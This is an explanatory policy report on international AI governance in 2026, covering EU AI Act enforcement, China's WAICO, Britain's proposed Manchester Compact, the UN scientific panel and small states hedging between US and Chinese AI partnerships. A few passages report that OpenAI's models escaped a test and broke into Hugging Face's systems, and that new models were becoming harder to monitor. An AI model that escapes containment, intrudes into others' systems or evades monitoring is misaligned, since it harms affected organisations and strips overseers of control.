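The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote that the firm had found the office very cooperative until then, but that the office now expected providers to have their documents ready. It also put extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk.

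In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, which ones affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These are useful questions that a foreign ministry outside the EU could not force either company to answer. But the answers go to the Commission, so other governments benefit only from what it shares.

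The EU has also sometimes received information late. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

The AI Office has few of the experts it needs to check what companies report. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the office had 145 staff. Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In November, Pour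 Demain and others warned in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to check those claims independently and, where necessary, to go beyond asking questions and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

### Does the Brussels effect work for frontier models?

EU law could affect people in Brazil or Japan even if their governments never copy it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies that follow EU rules to sell in Europe also follow them elsewhere, because making one product for everybody is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. For example, after the EU required phones to have USB-C sockets, Apple put them in new iPhones everywhere. Foreign governments may later adopt the same rule, sometimes because companies that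 already comply want their competitors to face the same costs.

Bradford set out five conditions for this. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the willingness to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move outside the EU's jurisdiction, and the product must be hard to split into regional versions.

The European market has about 450 million people, most of them well off by world standards. Nearly all the leading American developers signed at least part of the Code of Practice, which suggests they want to keep selling there.

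The Commission's capacity for enforcement is more doubtful. It has strong legal powers but only 72 people in the two teams that matter most for frontier models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That would make sense, because fewer than ten companies build most of these models and a small team can learn a lot about each company.

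The EU's duties for the most advanced models are stricter than anything in American federal law, and the Omnibus left them in place, but the Commission must also be willing to enforce them under pressure. On 1 July 2026, the day after the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". In the same briefing, he said that the EU looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about getting access to Mythos. Later that month the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The fine shows that the Commission will act against a large American company despite such threats, though it has decades of experience with competition cases and almost none with frontier models.

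Bradford's condition that companies cannot move out of a regulator's reach is harder to meet. A developer with European customers cannot escape the AI Act by moving its head office from California to Dubai, but it can keep a model out of Europe or release it there later. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Both disputes mostly concerned personal data, but a developer could respond to the AI Act in the same way.

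Even a short delay matters when models improve this fast. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after Mythos 5, so a company that held each model back from Europe for three months would leave its customers there about one version behind. It would risk losing them to a rival that launched on time. That risk would be smaller if every American developer also delayed, although some customers would then turn to Mistral, the leading French developer, or to Chinese open-weight models.

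Bradford's theory also assumes that companies decide where to sell. In June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic. The company had strong commercial reasons to keep its European customers, but it could not serve them, even if it made concessions to the AI Office.

How easily a developer can limit a change in a frontier model to one region depends on the rule. Developers train their largest models at enormous cost and would rarely train a second one just for Europe. If European copyright law leads a developer to leave some books out of the training data, users everywhere get a model trained without them. The same is broadly true of safety tests, since a developer that has found a way to reduce a dangerous ability has little reason to apply it only in Europe. Labels on AI-generated images and release dates are much easier to vary by region, because software can check where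 a user is.

The Brussels effect is therefore most plausible for the work that developers do before release, but it is still hard to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and California now requires such frameworks too. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons may be following EU law, California law or its own policy. Better evidence would be a company following a practice that only EU law requires in the products it sells to Americans as well.

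### China: an organisation and free models

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. A report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The agreement includes promises to uphold the UN Charter, put people first, and help make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

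The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, namely Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to at least 37. Membership does not require loyalty to China, since Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica three weeks before it signed.

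WAICO's main promise is capacity building, which means helping countries get the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI themselves. Chinese officials presented it as a partner that would narrow the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries, not an exclusive club. At the same conference in Shanghai, China's planning agency published an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security, and a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries. An Asian diplomat quoted by The Next Web thought China had already made progress with this approach in Southeast Asia.

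Tanner and colleagues summarised a July meeting at which experts described WAICO as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. The experts said it had no Western members, few African ones and few high-level signatories. The claim about African members looks wrong, because The Next Web counted ten African countries among the 29 founders, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined two weeks later. The claim about the signatories' rank has more support, because only Brunei and Togo sent ministers when eight governments signed at the end of July. The other six relied on their embassies in Beijing.

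The criticism about commitments is the most important one, and the public evidence supports it. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no budget, no training places and no duty to share technology. WAICO is new and may well add these later. A government such as Tanzania's could judge it by whether it has trained Tanzanian engineers or supplied computing power by the end of 2027.

WAICO also has no announced role in testing models or regulating developers. China itself requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer many chatbots to the public there. Experts at the July meeting noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories of risk as the international reports on AI safety: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. But these rules protect users in China, and joining WAICO gives a country no power to enforce them.

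#### Would Beijing restrict its own models?

Chinese developers have probably done more for foreign users than Chinese diplomats. Participants in the July meeting suggested that China had delivered capacity building mostly through open models. A health ministry in Dar es Salaam can download Alibaba's Qwen, adapt it to Swahili and run it on its own servers. Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government could then switch it off, as the American government did with Fable 5. The ministry would still need chips and skilled staff, and it should check the model for political bias and weak safeguards. The models are good publicity for China, but they give governments little reason to join WAICO because the weights are free to everyone.

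The supply of new models is less secure. Tanner and colleagues relayed a view that China was moving towards "hybrid" openness, in which commercial pressure leads developers to stage their releases. A developer might sell access to its best model for some months before publishing the weights, or publish only a smaller version. Staged releases of this kind would be business decisions, so they would be weak evidence that Beijing itself plans to restrict leading models.

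Beijing can already restrict technology exports. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. It could also require permission to export the weights of a model that was very good at hacking. Countries that had already downloaded earlier models would keep them, but those models would soon fall behind, and their users would have no more right to the next version than Anthropic's foreign customers had in June.

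### Britain: the Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham first announced in September 2026 that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described Britain's proposed role as that of an "honest broker". On 30 November, Burnham made the case more urgently to a committee of MPs. UK AISI had just warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, though it said it remained highly uncertain about this.

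The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- People keep control of AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

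Burnham told the MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). That would be a considerable change, since UK AISI now tests models only when developers let it. Otherwise the guardrails are general enough for almost any government to accept. They do not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or include penalties for ignoring them. Burnham called them the start of a conversation. UK AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before the December meeting in Miami, where the United States hands the G20 presidency to Britain.

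The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, so working through it would spare Britain from choosing between a Western club and WAICO. Britain has brought all three together before, when they signed a declaration on AI risks at its Bletchley Park summit in 2023. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and they normally need every member's agreement, so the Trump administration, which has said it opposes global AI governance, could effectively veto one. Burnham may have had that veto in mind when he told the MPs that he was borrowing the word "guardrails" from Trump.

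Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to a "coalition of the willing" on AI. Burnham will find some support in Brussels. Uuk reported in November that, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, the EU was renewing its own push for a global pact through the G7, G20 and UN.

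Britain would be asking other governments to accept principles that it has not put into its own law. It plans to seek international agreement before introducing an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs want stronger oversight at home. This order is understandable, because a British law could upset the US government just before negotiations and might make developers less willing to show UK AISI their models. But without a law, Britain depends on the companies' goodwill for the transparency it wants to promote. Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it keeps its AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies were themselves worried and had told him that governments needed to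 step in.

For a smaller country, the most useful part of the plan may be Burnham's promise to share UK AISI's expertise with other governments. A new testing team in Chile could learn how to design a hacking test from people who have run dozens. The Budget provided another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defences, so Britain can probably afford some of this. But UK AISI could not pass on its access to unreleased models, which it nearly lost itself in September, so Chile would still have to ask the developers for access.

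### The United Nations: evidence and a seat for everyone

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring them all together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Most of these countries are not members of the G7, the G20 or the Network of testing bodies. The United States took part at working level, represented by a White House adviser who spoke about economic growth and wider use of AI.

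The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report at the meeting. The panel has 40 members from all regions of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, lead it. The report addresses a problem for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may not get clear evidence in time.

One of its findings is that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year. An annual report will therefore describe much weaker systems than those on sale, though the panel also plans shorter papers on particular subjects.

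The report also finds that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. The other 191 member states share the remaining 10 percent, which is why so many governments feel shut out. The report argues that this divide affects who can influence how AI develops, as well as who has access to it.

Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. This probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, and it lets every government draw its own conclusions. American officials could cite the figures on computing power as proof of their country's success, and Chinese officials as a reason to join WAICO.

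#### Capacity or safety first?

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, and most other groups ranked safety first.

This ranking makes sense for a government with no frontier developers and very few computers. Such a government cannot make an American company test its models more carefully, but it can train its own engineers if someone helps to pay for the training. Governments can hold this ranking and still care about safety. A country that wants to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Yoruba needs trained testers, and paying for them would improve both safety and local expertise.

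The result still favours China's approach over Britain's. WAICO promises what governments put first, though it has delivered little so far, while three of the four British guardrails are mainly about controlling risks. Burnham will also need the agreement of Brazil and Indonesia, which belong to the G20 and have signed up to WAICO. He might win more support for the Manchester Compact by offering to train their testers than by warning again about losing control of AI.

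The UN has little money for building capacity and no power to impose safety rules. One participant in the July meeting of experts thought its best role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new rules. Even that role is not secure, because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, although it gave the scientific panel a three-year mandate.

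## When does a smaller state gain from aligning, and when from hedging?

A small state does best by aligning with Washington when it needs something only Washington can supply, such as licences for advanced chips, and expects the supply to last. Hedging makes more sense for a country with a powerful neighbour it cannot risk offending, especially if it also has something the United States would be very reluctant to lose. Kazakhstan, which borders China and mines about 40 percent of the world's uranium, joined both the American and the Chinese AI partnerships within three weeks in the summer of 2026.

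### What counts as hedging?

Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist, developed an influential account of hedging by studying how South-East Asian states dealt with a rising China. In *How Do Weaker States Hedge?* (2016), Kuik described hedging as a form of insurance. The state refuses to take sides and adopts counteracting measures towards the rival powers, so that it has a fallback if relations with one of them go wrong. As with other insurance, the state gives something up even when nothing goes wrong, because it usually gets less from each power than a loyal partner would.

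A ministry that buys American chips and Chinese software is hedging if it keeps the Chinese supplier so that it could manage without the American one, but not if it chose each product only because it was the best value.

Kuik places hedging between balancing (resisting a power with arms and allies) and bandwagoning (accepting a junior role beside it in return for rewards). Aligning on AI is a mild form of bandwagoning, because a regulator can copy American testing methods without its government backing Washington on Taiwan. A state can also go alone, relying as far as possible on its own models, tests and computers.

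| What it costs a regulator | Aligning with Washington | Hedging | Going alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A small team that can apply American guidance | People who can work with two sets of rules and keep their secrets apart | Enough researchers to design tests from scratch |
| Access | Good while relations are good, poor if they sour | Later or narrower access to closed American models | Only what is on sale or free to download |
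| Trade | Limits on Chinese suppliers, and possible retaliation from Beijing | Possible penalties from either side | Higher prices and fewer suppliers |
| Freedom to legislate | Pressure to keep rules light | More room, though both powers may object | Complete on paper, but developers can skip a small market |

Staffing may limit hedging more than anything else. A testing team of ten cannot learn two countries' methods as well as it could learn one country's, and hiring people who understand frontier models is difficult even for Britain.

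### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government values its options as follows, on a scale where higher is better.

| | American access lasts | Washington cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning | 10 | 2 |
| Hedging | 7 | 5 |

If p is the chance of a cut, aligning is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p on average, or 10 − 8p. Hedging is worth 7(1 − p) + 5p, or 7 − 2p. The two are equal when p is one half, so the government should align if it thinks p is lower than that and hedge if it thinks p is higher.

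Washington can change this by punishing states that hedge. Suppose it does so half the time, and punishment lowers the value of hedging by 4 if access lasts. The average loss is then 2, so hedging is worth 5 whether or not access is cut, and aligning is worth more as long as p is below 0.625. If Washington punished every state that hedged, the threshold would rise to 0.7.

The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models made hedging look more attractive, because it showed that allies too could lose access overnight. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) cited experts who thought that case-by-case decisions on access were undermining the sale of American AI abroad. Pressure to choose sides, by contrast, makes hedging less attractive.

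In May, a ministry might have put the chance that Washington would cut it off at 20 percent, which made aligning worth 8.4 and hedging 6.6. If the June order raised that estimate to 55 percent, hedging would have moved ahead, by 5.9 to 5.6. In August the ministry read that Washington might exclude partners that also worked with China. If it now expected to be punished for hedging half the time, the value of hedging fell to 5 and aligning was ahead again. But a government that threatens its partners for working with others may also be readier to cut them off. If the threat raised the ministry's estimate of a cutoff to 65 percent, aligning would be worth only 4.8, and the threat would have pushed the ministry back toward hedging.

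These estimates may be too pessimistic. The June controls lasted 18 days, about 5 percent of a year. If p meant the share of the year without access, aligning would still be worth 9.6 and hedging 6.9. This is probably the right way to count for a company that uses a model to write reports. But a short loss of access can do much more damage to a testing body in the weeks before a launch, or to a hospital whose software stops working.

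#### What the model leaves out

A risk-averse government will hedge sooner. If it values outcomes by their square roots, a common way to model risk aversion, it switches to hedging when the chance of a cut reaches about 39 percent instead of 50.

Beijing can also impose penalties. If China took 2 from every aligned state, whatever Washington did, aligning would be worth 8 or 0 instead of 10 or 2. The threshold would drop from one half to one sixth, which helps explain why a country on China's border may hedge when a distant one would not.

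The calculation also assumes that a cut is equally likely for both kinds of state. In June, aligned states had no protection. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. If officials lifted a future ban country by country, a state with Chinese companies in its data centres might wait longest.

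A hedging state may also lose its fallback. In August, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. If it imposed them, hedging would be worth less than 5 after a US cutoff.

Finally, the payoffs are fixed, whereas real states can bargain over them. ANKASAM's *Kazakhstan’s Multi-Vector Foreign Policy in Artificial Intelligence* describes ties with several powers as a source of leverage. A country that could plausibly align with Beijing may get a better offer from Washington than one that has already committed itself. This works only while Washington thinks it can still win the country over.

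### Why Kazakhstan joined both

Kazakhstan calls its foreign policy "multi-vector", meaning that it seeks useful relations with China, Russia, the United States and Europe without depending on any of them. On 25 June 2026, its deputy prime minister and AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the American statement on AI opportunity in Washington. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions hopes of investment, technology transfer and help financing projects. Kazakhstan wanted to process its own minerals and make battery and chip parts instead of just exporting raw materials.

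Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement of WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed an AI conference there the next day. According to *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by Akorda, the presidential office, he called the creation of the organisation a decision of "historic significance". He offered to host its first meeting and its regional office for Central Asia, and asked for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. Three weeks after Madiyev had signed a text favouring light regulation, Tokayev also said he was proud that Kazakhstan had adopted a law on AI.

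RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* attributes the double membership to Kazakhstan's need for technology from both powers and for a say in the rules. WAICO plausibly offers more of a say because it is new and has not yet settled how it will work. Pax Silica's offer was mainly commercial, but so was much of China's. During Tokayev's July visit, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value above $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Some involved Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that Washington has sanctioned for years.

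Kazakhstan may not have needed to join WAICO to get these deals, since Chinese companies also do business in Singapore and South Korea, which have not joined. Signing probably brought Tokayev goodwill in Beijing and a chance to host meetings, but also suspicion in Washington.

### The letter that Washington drafted

In *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, a Reuters report of 14 August, Martina (2026) described a draft State Department letter to the signatories of the June statement. In the draft, the department called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment that a state could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China. An American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was the only country then known to have joined both groups.

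The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send it or whether officials might still change it. The department refused to comment on a leaked document, and the Kazakh embassy in Washington did not reply. Almost four weeks later, The Times of Central Asia found no public evidence that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. By early December, there was still no public report that the department had sent the letter.

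Washington apparently did raise the matter in person. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) cites a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about membership in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The Kazakh officials' response is not public.

The draft was weak even as a threat. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) summarised criticism that the draft set no deadline, did not define a conflicting commitment, and gave no penalty beyond exclusion for refusing to choose. By August, Pax Silica had brought its members few tangible benefits, so exclusion alone would have done Kazakhstan little harm, far less than a refusal to license advanced chips.

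Kazakhstan could also have argued that the wording did not apply to it. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) examined the government's published summary of the WAICO agreement and found no commitments on data sharing, access to computing, procurement or controlled technology. There is therefore little to conflict with Pax Silica's expectations, at least until WAICO starts work. Washington's stronger point was the American official's doubt that a country could be a trusted partner in one system while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision.

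#### What Kazakhstan did next

Kazakhstan kept both memberships and continued to make agreements with both powers. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, its academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to build an AI platform for research. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) treated this as a sign that Kazakhstan would not give in. But the academies must have been preparing the agreement before the leak, so it is stronger evidence that Kazakhstan didn't change course than that it was responding to US pressure.

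Tokayev came closer to an answer shortly before a regional summit in Bishkek, when he told Xinhua that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure" and that Kazakhstan's approach matched China's on fair access to technology. He did not mention the letter or announce any change to Kazakhstan's place in Pax Silica.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, visited Astana on 23 October. The AI ministry, hoping to attract Nvidia's partners, showed him its plans for Data Center Valley, a cluster of up to one gigawatt in the coal town of Ekibastuz. But The Times of Central Asia had listed Data Center Valley among the projects in July's Chinese agreements. If American chips and Chinese contractors ended up at the same site, American officials would have a concrete reason to object.

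On 9 November, Kemelova (2026) still wrote of two partnerships in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. On 5 December, Madiyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s deputy PM*, presented his country to American readers as a growing market for American technology. He noted that its annual exports of IT services had grown from $33.5 million to more than $1.1 billion in five years, and that it had been invited to the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

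Kazakhstan suffered no publicly known penalty in the first five months, probably in part because the United States needs its minerals. In 2025, 28 percent of the uranium delivered to US civilian reactor operators came from Kazakhstan, a share second only to Canada's. The United States also wants Kazakh tungsten and gallium. Pushing Kazakhstan out of Pax Silica would damage the supply chains the initiative is supposed to protect.

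Washington may also accept a partial separation. Asked in January about countries close to China, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", and distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing. On that basis, Kazakhstan could sell tungsten to Americans and train engineers with the Chinese without much trouble. But Helberg said this before WAICO existed, and the distinction doesn't help with a shared data centre.

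Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant on Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both groups was not a mistake, but that Kazakhstan had probably not expected the United States to draw a red line. He also doubted that Kazakhstan would choose Washington over Beijing on some questions. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, expected American pressure to fail but conceded that Kazakhstan depends on other countries for much of its advanced hardware, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026).

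If American pressure grew, Kazakhstan might even be able to back out of WAICO quietly. Its parliament could delay ratification, and the president would not have to withdraw a signature he had praised in front of Xi Jinping. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO has 38 founding members and that China became the first member to approve the founding agreement only in November.

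Uzbekistan signed up to WAICO but also wants American technology. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in August that American companies had the best chips and models, that Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both". Other states will find this approach hard to copy. A poor country without Uzbekistan's uranium could also ask for both, but Washington would lose less by refusing it.

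### How do Singapore, South Korea and India handle the choice?

These three countries belong to Pax Silica and have stayed out of WAICO. India is not small, and South Korea has some of the world's most important chip factories, but all three rely on American technology that they cannot replace soon.

#### Singapore

Singapore has led much of the Network's joint testing, but in November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asia, that was built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Qwen was attractive because its developers had trained it on text in 119 languages and dialects, including many from the region.

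Choosing Qwen for the languages it supports would count as shopping under Kuik's definition. But the programme also kept a version based on Gemma, so it could continue if either supplier stopped publishing models. This gives Singapore some insurance without joining a Chinese organisation. The State Department's draft letter was about memberships, so it would not have caused Singapore any trouble.

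Singapore's caution did not protect it from the American chip rule of November 2026, which was a response to the risk of smuggling. The country could probably reduce that risk more by inspecting warehouses than by changing its AI models.

#### South Korea

South Korea has less room to hedge because it is a military ally of the United States, but it still makes its own AI rules. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The act also imposes additional safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

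The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. American technology companies had objected to parts of the act, and Washington was pressing Seoul on digital rules more generally. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, such as those on online platforms and network fees, would not discriminate against American companies. The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act.

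The small fines are hard to attribute to American pressure, because the Korean parliament passed the act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Pressure may have contributed to the delay in enforcement, but Korean start-ups had also asked for more time, so the delay might well have happened anyway. Four days after the act took effect, Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent. He complained that parliament had been slow to approve a trade and investment deal, and did not cite the AI law.

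South Korea's freedom to legislate will face a harder test when one of its regulators wants to fine an American developer.

#### India

India's case shows that Washington sometimes punishes hedging. In August 2025 Trump added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. He removed it in February 2026 after India, according to the White House, committed to stop buying the oil. India, which had not been among the first members of Pax Silica, signed the declaration two weeks later.

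The tariff concerned oil, so it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a country that used Chinese AI. But a government can hardly assume that there is no risk of punishment. The tariff lasted only about six months and ended after negotiations, so a large country may be able to hedge and then negotiate an end to any penalty.

China is a poor fallback for India. After a deadly border clash in 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and few Indian ministers would want to rely on a Chinese supplier. India hedges mainly through its own industry and its ties with Europe.

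Aligning on regulation requires little change from India. Its government published AI guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws instead of proposing a new one. A promise to support innovation-friendly rules therefore committed India to what it had already decided to do. A government about to introduce compulsory testing would have to give up much more to make the same promise.

### Does a national model bring independence?

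A country that distrusts both powers might build its own model. Many are trying. Cameron Kerry counted about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries, though these include data centres and research programmes as well as language models, and few aim to match the best American systems.

A national model, like any model a country runs on its own servers, protects users from suddenly losing access. Its developers also learn how models work, and a testing institute could later hire some of them.

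For most countries, though, a "national" model is an adapted foreign one. KazLLM, a Kazakh model from 2024, is based on Meta's Llama, as SEA-LION partly was. Adapting an existing model is a sensible way to save money, and the ministry keeps its copy even if Meta stops publishing new models. But the adapted model inherits any hidden flaws or political bias in the original, and it falls behind if developers stop releasing better open models.

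South Korea tried to avoid this. In 2025 it chose five teams to compete for public support and asked them to build models from scratch. The technology company Naver turned out to have used a component from Alibaba's Qwen that converts images into a form the model can process. The government dropped Naver from the competition in January 2026. If one of Asia's strongest technology companies found it convenient to borrow from Alibaba, a ministry with a few dozen engineers will find it hard to avoid doing the same.

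Even a model built entirely domestically needs chips. The Government of Kazakhstan's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026) describes alem.gpt, an assistant that helps citizens use public services and runs in Kazakhstan on Nvidia H200 processors. South Korea's plans likewise depend on more than 260,000 processors that Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply to the country's government and companies. India rents subsidised processors, most of them American-designed, to its developers.

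National projects thus move much of the dependence from models to chips, which is an improvement because installed chips keep working. Suppose a country has 1,000 processors and replaces 200 of them each year. If Washington stopped granting licences, the country would have 800 working processors after one year and 600 after two, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 lost all access in a day. The country would have time to negotiate, ration its computing or look for Chinese hardware, though its machines would age while everyone else's improved.

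A government that builds a national model to escape American conditions might still face them when it orders processors. Washington can ask about a data centre's customers before it licenses the next shipment, and the buyer will need another shipment within a few years. G42, the Emirati company, removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States.

South Korea is in a better position because the dependence is mutual, since Nvidia's processors need memory chips made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Kazakhstan's uranium gives it similar leverage, though uranium has no direct link with AI. A country without such an asset would have only money to secure its independence. In the invented example, hedging is worth at least 5 even after a cut, so going alone would be better only if it were worth more than that, which it probably isn't for most small states.

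A national model also does nothing for a regulator that wants to examine a new American one, which its citizens may well use anyway.

### Could smaller states test models together?

Pooling would help with the shortage of testers. Suppose a thorough test of one model costs $2 million, and five countries each want to test the same four models every year. Working separately, they would spend $40 million. Sharing the main tests would cut that to $8 million. Each country might spend another $200,000 per model to check local languages and laws, adding $4 million in total. Each country would then pay $2.4 million instead of $8 million. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of running the partnership, but the saving is large enough to cover a good deal of it.

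The Network's joint exercises show that countries can divide the work, but also that those running the tests have more control over the method. A pool of small states could take turns running the tests, or publish its testing software so that any member could repeat them. It should also let members try different methods, or they would all miss the same problems.

Open-weight models are the obvious place for a testing pool to start, because nobody needs permission to test them and many small states use them in public services. A pool that tested Qwen for bias, unsafe advice and vulnerability to hijacking would give health ministries in several countries information they need. It could also test the public versions of American models by paying for ordinary access.

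Testing closed models before release would be much harder. A developer might prefer one secure arrangement with five countries to five separate ones, and five countries are a bigger market than one. But each additional member is another possible source of leaks, and American officials would judge the group by its least trusted member. This is a problem for the ASEAN countries, which agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Indonesia, Laos, Brunei and Vietnam have signed up to WAICO. A joint team could certainly test an open model like Qwen, but if it asked Anthropic for an unreleased model, Washington would probably want to know which other countries would have access.
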